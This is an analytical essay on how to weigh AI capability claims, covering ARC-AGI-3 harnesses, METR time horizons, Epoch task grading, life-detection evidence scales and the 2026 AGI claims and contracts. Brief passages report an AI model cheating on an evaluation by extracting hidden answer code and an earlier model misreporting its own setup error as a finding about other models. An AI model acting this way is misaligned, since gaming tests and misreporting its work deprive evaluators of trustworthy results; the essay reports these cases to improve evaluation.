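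In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
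|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, but at maximum effort the gap between harnesses is still about 36 points. Effort matters a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where Astra solves almost all the games at every setting. A researcher who used only the standard harness might conclude that Astra needs high effort to solve them.

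The right score depends on what the test is meant to measure. The standard harness partly measures how well a model chooses what to write down for later moves. People remember their reasoning between moves, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions in which people played. But it uses features that each company designs for its own models, which makes it harder to compare companies. ARC Prize says the standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

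Before Astra came out, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which predates Astra, solved all six levels after OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support the complaint.

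ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more moves than people. But in the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. Still, ARC Prize does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that two executives who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with Astra named no test or threshold.

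### Half the time, or four times in five

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the "50% time horizon" as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

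Both figures come from one curve. METR (2026) models the probability of success on a task of length t in a way that is equivalent to

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives a length of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is only about a tenth. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data:

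| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6 looks twice as capable as GPT-5.2 at 50%, but the two are almost level at 80%. Neither comparison is very secure, because the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% and 27 to 170 minutes at 80%.

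The same curve implies a horizon for Opus 4.6 of about 18 minutes at 90% reliability and about 20 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure isn't believable, and METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Leaving a model unsupervised often requires that kind of reliability, so the published horizons are little help in deciding whether to do it.

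The curve can also give a model a shorter 50% horizon for better performance. METR recalculated the horizons of Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The real model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve had to become shallower to fit those failures, which raised the 50% horizon. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to about 7 hours.

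Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task's difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Hours are therefore not a ratio scale of AI ability.

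The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It therefore makes sense to use the horizons to track progress, but to be careful about writing a threshold such as "eight hours" into a rule.

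These models are no longer the newest. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

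### An index and a week's work

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and are roughly tied on it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch also compared six models in November on tasks from its own employees' work. When people graded the models' work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

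Each grade is the share of checklist items a model passed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the previous round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. They warn that 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way there, because it may have passed the easier items. In a pilot experiment, for example, an earlier version of Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. An employee who submitted that work would have to redo it, however good the rest was.

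Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks might overstate how well models do real jobs, partly because many contain only tasks that are easy to grade. An index that combines several benchmarks can also hide differences between them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on such an index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

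Hand grading also has problems. Epoch AI's tasks come from one organization that does a lot of research and writing, and a law firm might rank the models differently. The set of tasks also changes. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and removing tasks that models can do lowers the average score. The 17-point gap therefore shows that two models can tie on an index and differ a lot at a particular job, but it doesn't prove that Fable is more capable in general.

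### Checks for a new test

Suppose a framework has a level for systems that can "complete a day of software work without help", and someone has written a test for it. Four checks on that test would catch most of the faults described above. The checks are inferred from these cases, though scientists routinely use versions of the first three.

The test should first be tried on something that definitely has the property. Here, skilled programmers could take it under the same conditions as the models. If they fail, the instructions may be unclear or the marking wrong. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, but no one has succeeded at some of them in its trials, so it estimates how long those would take a person. The known cases should include difficult ones, since a GCMS that worked on garden soil could still miss sparse life in a desert. Nobody in 1976 knew to add perchlorate to a practice sample.

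Next, something that lacks the property should fail the test. Viking used preheated soil for this check, but it was an imperfect control because heat can destroy reactive chemicals as well as microbes. A known negative works best if it resembles something that has the property in every other respect. For software tasks, it could be a program that has no information about the problem and only looks for flaws in the grading. If it passes, some of the models may have passed the same way.

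Evaluators have to watch for cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts, so a single figure would have been misleading.

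The designers then need a second instrument with different weaknesses. Two automatically graded benchmarks may share the same faults, like two mercury thermometers made from the same glass. Human judges are slower and may disagree about quality, but they notice flaws such as a cluttered chart. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an instrument that uses human judges, the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI work on freelance projects with work by paid professionals. When the index began, the best system matched the professionals on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The later runs also used better harnesses, so the increase isn't due to the models alone.

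Company data can also serve as a second instrument. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam estimated those horizons from index scores instead of measuring them. The rest is probably because real work is messier than METR's tasks.

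When two instruments disagree, averaging their results is a poor solution. The disagreement on Viking was a reason to find out how little organic matter the GCMS could detect, but that estimate of a million cells took 25 years to appear.

Finally, evaluators should report the harness and success rate along with the result. If "a day" means eight hours, Opus 4.6 reaches the level at 50% success but misses it by a wide margin at 80%, on the same curve. Both choices should depend on the decision the level will inform. A company that checks all of a model's code might be satisfied with 50%, while one that plans to run the code unchecked needs a much higher rate, measured in the harness it will use.

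Even a low success rate can matter for a dangerous ability, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt at breaking into a server has an independent 10% chance of working, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts works. Real attempts aren't that independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could do should therefore run each task many times, in the most capable harness available, and report both the model's average success rate and the number of tasks it completed at least once.

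## Grading the strength of the evidence

Levels of performance, generality and autonomy describe only how capable or independent an AI system is. How sure people can be of a rating is a separate question and needs its own scale, just as a weather forecast gives both the amount of rain expected and the chance that it will fall. Astrobiologists have built such scales for claims about life on other planets, although they still disagree about what life is.

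### From a possible signal to confirmation

In 1996 David McKay and colleagues announced evidence of ancient microbes in ALH84001, a meteorite from Mars. It contained carbonate globules, tiny magnetic crystals and organic molecules. They accepted that each could have formed without life, but argued that life best explained them together. President Bill Clinton commented publicly, and *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (Albergaria, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports that NASA counted more than a thousand US television stories in under a week. Other researchers gradually found non-biological explanations, and most scientists now think the meteorite is probably not evidence of life.

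Marc Neveu and colleagues published the Ladder of Life Detection in 2018 to help scientists plan missions. It requires measurements that are sensitive enough, free of contamination and repeatable. The measured feature has to be detectable, likely to survive over time, reliably different from what lifeless chemistry produces and compatible with what is known about life. Scientists should accept a biological explanation only after exhausting the others.

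The Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale is for journalists and the public as well as scientists. Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth* that people too often treat the search for life as all or nothing. The public heard that ALH84001 contained signs of life and later that it didn't, so the episode looked like a blunder, though it taught researchers a lot about what counts as evidence. The scale has seven levels, and a claim can move down as well as up. Green and colleagues judge that ALH84001 reached level 3. They modeled the scale partly on NASA's technology readiness levels, which track an instrument from first principles to successful use in space.

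### A gas on K2-18 b

In 2023 astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope reported a hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS) on K2-18 b, a planet larger than Earth that probably has a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. On Earth, DMS comes overwhelmingly from living things such as marine plankton. The statistical confidence was only about 1σ, which random noise often reaches, but BBC News called the finding a "tantalising sign of possible life" in a headline. In 2025 astronomers reported a stronger signal, at 3.4σ. If the statistical model was right, noise alone would produce a signal that strong less than once in a thousand tries.

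The table applies the CoLD scale to this claim. The last column is an inference from research published in 2026, not an official rating.

| Level | What scientists have to do | DMS on K2-18 b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a possible sign of life | Disputed, because other molecules may explain the data |
| 2 | Rule out contamination | Easier for a telescope in space, which doesn't look through Earth's air |
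| 3 | Show that life could exist there | Disputed, because nobody knows whether the planet has an ocean |
| 4 | Rule out known non-biological sources | Not done |
| 5 | Find another, independent sign of life | Not done |
| 6 | Rule out explanations proposed since the announcement | Not done |
| 7 | Confirm the result with independent follow-up observations | Not done |

The claim is in doubt at level 1. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes a reanalysis which found that several hydrocarbons, such as propyne, can explain the data better than DMS. The original comparison included only a small set of molecules, so DMS may have fit best because better candidates were left out.

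Even a certain detection of DMS would leave the claim well short of level 4. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) calculates that chemistry without life could make enough of the gas to match the low end of the reported amount. This requires at least about 10 parts per million of hydrogen sulfide deep in the atmosphere and depends heavily on the speed of one intermediate reaction. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) concludes that DMS may no longer be an irrefutable sign of life. The 3.4σ figure measured confidence that a gas was present, under one set of assumptions about which gases to consider, rather than confidence that life was.

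In May 2026, *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common* still described the status of K2-18 b as actively debated. It also notes that the planet attracts attention partly because it is unusually easy to study, and predicts that the first sign of life astronomers detect will come from an easy target rather than a typical inhabited planet.

A stronger candidate is a Martian rock in which NASA's Perseverance rover found organic carbon in 2024, along with minerals in a "leopard spot" pattern that microbes often produce on Earth. NASA called this a potential biosignature and placed it low on the CoLD scale. In June 2026, rover data confirmed large carbon molecules in the same rock formation, Thompson (2026) reports in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*. These could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and only samples returned to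 Earth can settle which, according to Inyama (2026) in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*. Green and colleagues anticipated this limit in 2021, estimating that the rover alone could reach level 3 and that returned samples could reach level 6 or higher.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

Level 4 requires scientists to rule out all known non-biological sources of a signal. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Confidence of Life Detection*, object that meeting this requirement can justify either high or low confidence. Life is a strong candidate if many teams have spent decades looking for other explanations and none has worked, but ruling out the known explanations means little if hardly anyone has looked. They call this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and think research on lifeless imitations of life has barely begun.

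Astronomers and geologists have often run into this problem. In 1957 William Sinton thought that certain bands in the light from Mars made plant life there "extremely likely", but they turned out to come from Earth's atmosphere. In 2016 Allen Nutman and colleagues ruled out a non-biological origin for layered structures in 3.7-billion-year-old rock in Greenland and attributed them to microbes. Two years later another team proposed that deformation and chemical changes in the rock had produced them. Nutman's team still defends its interpretation.

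One might hope to replace the levels with a probability, using Bayes' theorem. If L means that life is present and E is the evidence, then

P(L given E) = P(E given L) × P(L) / [P(E given L) × P(L) + P(E given no L) × P(no L)].

Suppose scientists start with a 10% chance that a planet has life, and expect a living planet to produce the signal half the time. Detecting the signal raises the chance of life to 98% if a lifeless planet would produce it 0.1% of the time, but only to 36% if a lifeless planet would produce it 10% of the time. The result depends heavily on how often a lifeless planet would produce the signal, and Vickers and colleagues argue that nobody can responsibly estimate this until people have explored the non-biological possibilities much more thoroughly.

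Vickers and colleagues recommend using a chart from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that combines the strength of the evidence with the amount of agreement among experts. A committee using the chart shortly after the Greenland announcement could not have given a rating, because other geologists had not yet had time to respond. Vickers and colleagues consider this an advantage, since "it's too early to say" is sometimes the right answer.

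Vickers and colleagues are right to criticize level 4, but their chart only partly fixes the problem. Experts can all agree because they have all missed the same explanation, and the chart accounts for unknown explanations only if some experts are cautious enough to withhold agreement. Vickers and colleagues admit that a whole field might tend toward overconfidence, and suggest involving historians and philosophers. It would also help to report who looked for other explanations, how, and for how long.

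*An Alternative Approach for Assessing Biogenicity* raises the opposite objection, that such procedures treat "not life" as the default. Scientists don't pick specimens at random, so a possible microfossil they study is more likely to be real than an arbitrary speck. That seems right, but picking objects that look like life also selects the lifeless objects that most resemble it.

### What counts as a biosignature

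Astrobiologists also disagree about the word they use for evidence of life. *The Call for a New Definition of Biosignature*, by Gillen, Jeancolas and colleagues, compares two widely used definitions. NASA's 2003 Astrobiology Roadmap defined a biosignature as something "whose origin specifically requires a biological agent", so finding one would mean finding life. A 2018 definition by David Catling and colleagues requires only that it "provides evidence of life". Scientists could hardly ever use the word under NASA's definition, but the 2018 one would have let Percival Lowell apply it to the canals he thought he saw on Mars.

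Gillen and colleagues accept that different disciplines may need different definitions of life, but they want a single definition of "biosignature" because astrobiologists share journals and meetings. They propose that a finding should count as a biosignature only if life is a known possible explanation and scientists have "reasonably explored and ruled out" the non-biological ones. Until scientists have done so, the finding is a potential biosignature.

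By this standard petroleum is a biosignature. Decades of field and laboratory work established that it came from living things, though a minority of scientists long argued otherwise. The Greenland structures are a potential biosignature. Gillen and colleagues put ALH84001 in neither category because scientists in 1996 knew of some possible non-biological causes and couldn't rule them out. But that is almost exactly how they define a potential biosignature. It would be more consistent to say that the meteorite was one in 1996 and lost that status as better explanations appeared.

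Scientists who use an evidence scale still need to say what they are looking for. Green and colleagues want them to state whether their interpretation depends on a particular definition of life. The scale lets people with different definitions compare evidence, but only after each has made a claim specific enough to test.

### Is a number worth having?

In 2023 Adrian Lenardic and colleagues called the CoLD scale "an inapt and easily abused tool". They blamed misleading coverage on exaggerated language, such as "Earth 2.0" for a planet that only resembles Earth in size, and didn't think a number could correct it. Albergaria and colleagues note that others fear a scale could lead to unintentional censorship.

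The scale could be misused. Green wants researchers to rate their own papers, according to Inverse's *why scientist developed a scale for scoring signs of aliens*, and a press office could then announce that a finding had reached "level 3 out of 7". The levels are only ordinal, and ALH84001 also reached level 3, but many readers would think scientists were almost halfway to confirming life.

In 2024 Green and his co-authors replied that the scale was a starting point and that it gives credit for gradual progress. They also have a partial answer to Vickers. *Life on the Edge* (2025) notes that the scale deals with false alarms at two stages. The first covers explanations people already know, and the later one covers those they propose after the announcement. Level 6 therefore gives other scientists a chance to think of new explanations, though it doesn't record how hard they tried.

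A workshop of astrobiologists took a different approach. The *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) asks five questions about a claim instead of giving it a single number:

- Is the signal authentic?
- Have scientists identified it correctly?
- Could something other than life have produced it?
- Would life be likely to produce it in that environment?
- Is there independent evidence?

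Scientists can work on these in any order. This suits research on K2-18 b, because some researchers are studying non-biological sources of a gas while others doubt that the planet has it.

NASA asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the workshop's report. In *Communication of a Life Detection Result* (2022), the Academies found both the five questions and the CoLD scale useful, but expected it would be hard to get everyone to adopt one framework. They said a framework should never be compulsory, because requiring one could keep people out of the field. They also rejected the workshop's proposal for extra vetting before scientists talk to the media, because they thought it would conflict with peer review and hurt less established researchers.

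The reviewers also worried that a claim could stay at the same low level for years while scientists made real progress, and that the public would lose interest. They compared this with the Torino scale for asteroid hazards, which the press regularly uses to report that a threatening asteroid has turned out to be safe. Astronomers can often work out an asteroid's path with more observations, whereas scientists testing a claim about life may have to wait for a new spacecraft.

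### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In another interview, he said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

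As evidence, Brockman pointed to Astra's skill at operating a computer and its scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the AGI Society, which organizes research conferences on AGI, found that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold. Nobody could therefore say what result would have proved them wrong.

The AGI Society tried to fill the gap by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a person, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

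Astra had impressive results on some newer tests, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. However, the AGI Society's entry for the imitation game cites evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. Missing results make us less certain of Astra's abilities, but they aren't evidence that it is less capable.

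Evidence about one system can also be wrongly credited to another. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The proof is excellent evidence of what the internal model can do, but for Astra it is evidence of an ability to formalize and check difficult mathematics.

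The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to support a verdict. She also criticized OpenAI's definitions, such as "smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

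More testing could settle Walsh's wager, but not every dispute about AGI. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks current systems don't qualify because they need far more reading and computing power than a truly intelligent system should. The two could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they have different requirements for it.

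### An evidence scale for AI claims

Johnson is right that nobody can grade the evidence for "AGI has arrived" until someone defines AGI. Narrower claims about Astra are easier to grade. The five-step scale below is an untested illustration adapted from the life-detection scales. The last column applies it to the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people.

| Step | What someone has to show | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
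|---|---|---|
| 1. Result reported | A named system got a stated score on a stated test | Met |
| 2. Test contamination excluded | The system had not seen the answers or practiced on near copies | Partly met: players get no instructions, but practice on similar games is hard to rule out |
| 3. Other explanations tested | The score doesn't depend on outside help or a flaw in the grading | Partly met: ARC Prize compared two harnesses |
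| 4. Repeated by outsiders | People independent of the developer got the same result | Partly met: ARC Prize is independent of OpenAI, but it also designed the games |
| 5. Confirmed on new tasks | The system succeeded at further tasks that the claim predicted it could do | Open: this needs games made after Astra's release |

As with K2-18 b, the evidence doesn't follow the order of the steps. ARC Prize had done much of the work for step 4 while step 2 was still partly open, so reporting all five answers is more informative than reporting only the highest step. If a single number is needed, it should be the last step before the first gap, which here is step 1. That low number isn't evidence against Astra's ability, and careful work on step 2 could raise it without any change to the model.

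Even if Astra met all five steps, the claim would still be about games. As Walsh notes, ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which requires much broader evidence. None of the scores above covers most paid work, so the claim that Astra meets this definition has not reached step 1. In November, Epoch AI tested models, including a later version of Astra, on its own employees' tasks, and none met the standard there. That evidence is relevant but covers only one workplace.

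Step 3 has the same weakness as level 4 of the CoLD scale, because a system might get a high score in a way nobody has thought to check. AI researchers can deal with this more easily than astronomers can, because they can change the test and run it again the same week, and they can pay outsiders to look for other explanations. But they need continued access to the same version of the model, which a company can replace at any time.

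The capability rating and the evidence rating should stay separate. A pocket calculator can only do arithmetic, but the evidence that it is superhuman at arithmetic is very strong. A new model might be rated far more general based on a single test that has not been repeated. Averaging the two ratings could give the calculator and the new model the same score.

The amount of evidence needed depends on which mistake would be worse. Green and colleagues distinguish "stringent" measurements, which avoid false alarms, from "inclusive" ones, which avoid missing something real. If one test suggests that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a company has good reason to take precautions at step 1. But the company should wait for step 5 before letting the same model check the design of a bridge without an engineer, even if one test suggests that it can.

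## Attaching rules and contracts to levels

Once a rule or contract depends on a level, somebody has to decide by a deadline whether a system has reached it, and some people have a stake in the answer. Scientists can debate for years what a Martian rock means, but a customs officer has to decide promptly what to do with a shipment. Lawmakers and safety officers have handled living things under this pressure for decades without a theory of life.

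### Deciding what counts as a living organism

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, governs trade in genetically modified organisms, so its drafters had to say what an organism is. Article 3, reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, defines a living organism as "any biological entity capable of transferring or replicating genetic material". It explicitly includes sterile organisms, viruses and viroids (small loops of RNA that infect plants).

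Those few words settle the cases of the mule and the virus, which gave scientific definitions the most trouble. The drafters chose a boundary that suits the treaty, without discovering anything new about viruses. They probably included viruses because a modified virus can spread through the importing country's farms whether or not biologists would call it alive. They probably mentioned sterile organisms because an exporter of seedless modified plants could otherwise have argued that the treaty didn't apply to those plants.

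The treaty regulates only "living modified organisms", which must also have a new combination of genes produced by modern biotechnology. The article lists the techniques that count, such as injecting DNA into cells, and excludes traditional breeding. An official can therefore check which technique produced an organism without judging how alive it is.

Some borderline cases remain. A plasmid alone in a test tube can carry genes into a bacterium, but lawyers could argue about whether it is a "biological entity". Prions cause fatal brain diseases but fall outside the definition because they are proteins with no genetic material. Their exclusion does little harm, because laboratories have other safety rules for them.

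### Grading hazard instead of life

Those rules include the biosafety levels, which tell laboratories how to contain the agents they work with.

| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Work on an open bench, with handwashing and no food |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that creates a spray |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | All open work in cabinets, in a room that air flows into but not out of |
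| 4 | Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or completely sealed cabinets |

Biosafety officers choose a level by considering how severe a disease the agent causes, how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. They don't consider how alive it is. Ranking agents that way might nearly reverse the order, since *E. coli* is indisputably alive and many biologists would say that Ebola virus isn't. Laboratories usually handle human prions at level 2 or 3.

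The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the pathogen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories tested patients' swabs for the virus at level 2 but grew the virus at level 3. When an unfamiliar pathogen appears, laboratories can start with strict containment and relax it as they learn more.

The levels are only ordinal, which is enough here because each number stands for a list of precautions. Nobody needs to know how much worse level 4 is than level 3.

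### A contract that depended on AGI

In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter uses nearly the same wording.

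A phrase like that can express an ambition in a charter, but a contract needs something more concrete, as the programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI and Microsoft apparently saw this need too. Willison cites press reports that their 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

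People have mocked the $100 billion test, and it is absurd as a definition of intelligence, since a company could earn that much from a mediocre product with a captive market. But the parties to a contract can define a term however suits them, and these parties were dividing money. Accountants can count profits, whereas nobody has a list of all economically valuable work. The test's weak point was the word "able", because somebody still had to judge whether a system *could* earn the money before it had done so.

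Until October 2025 that somebody was OpenAI alone, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025). Aguilera Briones proposes an audit for such arrangements, covering who wrote the definition, who gains from each verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the definition. The answers are given in words, without scores, and an author's interest in the result doesn't prove that the definition is wrong. Aguilera Briones observes that, if the press reports are accurate, one party initially wrote the definition, had an interest in the verdict and was responsible for certifying it.

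The companies then changed the arrangement twice. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would now run to 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner.

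The panel was an improvement, but it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, so it could block a premature declaration but not correct a late one. It was a sensible safeguard for Microsoft because OpenAI stood to gain financially from declaring early. But Aguilera Briones notes that, while a laboratory can gain from announcing AGI when it is raising money, it can also gain from deferring the announcement when it would bring regulation.

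Meanwhile, leaders of both companies were playing down the term. The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" then. Defining the goal later may be reasonable in research, but a partner should not agree to payments that depend on a threshold the other side will define after seeing the results.

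In February 2026, the *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. Two months later, the companies amended the deal. Microsoft's license became non-exclusive but still ran to 2032. According to *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's revenue payments would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

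| Date | Test | Who decided | What depended on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 (reported) | Ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | The same |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition, not stated in the announcement | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusive rights, research rights and revenue payments |
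| April 2026 | None in the published terms | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the published terms don't make clear whether the panel still has any role or whether the parties had found the clause unworkable, though OpenAI did list "greater predictability" as a benefit in its announcement. When executives declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, none of the payments in the published terms depended on whether they were right.

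Dates and a cap work better than a definition of AGI for commercial purposes, but they don't limit a partner's access to the most powerful systems. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies", so the clause also kept those systems out of its partner's control. A license that lasts until 2032 whatever OpenAI builds no longer does this. Restoring that protection would require another safeguard, such as limits on how either company may use a model with particular dangerous abilities.

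### A law that depends on generality

The European Union can't avoid a definition through negotiation so easily, because its AI Act already uses one. The Act applies certain duties to a "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks (quoted in Open Future, 2025). Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge (2025) complain that "significant generality" is still undefined.

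The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a 2022 proposal to measure generality by counting how many tasks from an official EU list a system could do, with ten as a possible minimum. The proposal's preferred option was a pass mark on a standardized European test. More recently, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring models on several cognitive abilities and combining the scores into one measure.

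These methods at least examine what a model can do, but their results would again depend on how regulators divided the tasks and weighted the scores.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, instead relies mainly on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. According to its *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the Commission's example of an exception, a model that exceeds the threshold but only transcribes speech. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is general enough.

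This is a bit like judging somebody's French by the number of lessons they have taken, which is easy to check and usually informative, though some people learn faster than others. A developer can also estimate computation before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. The exact threshold was plainly a choice, since an earlier working paper had suggested 10²², a tenth of the final figure, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

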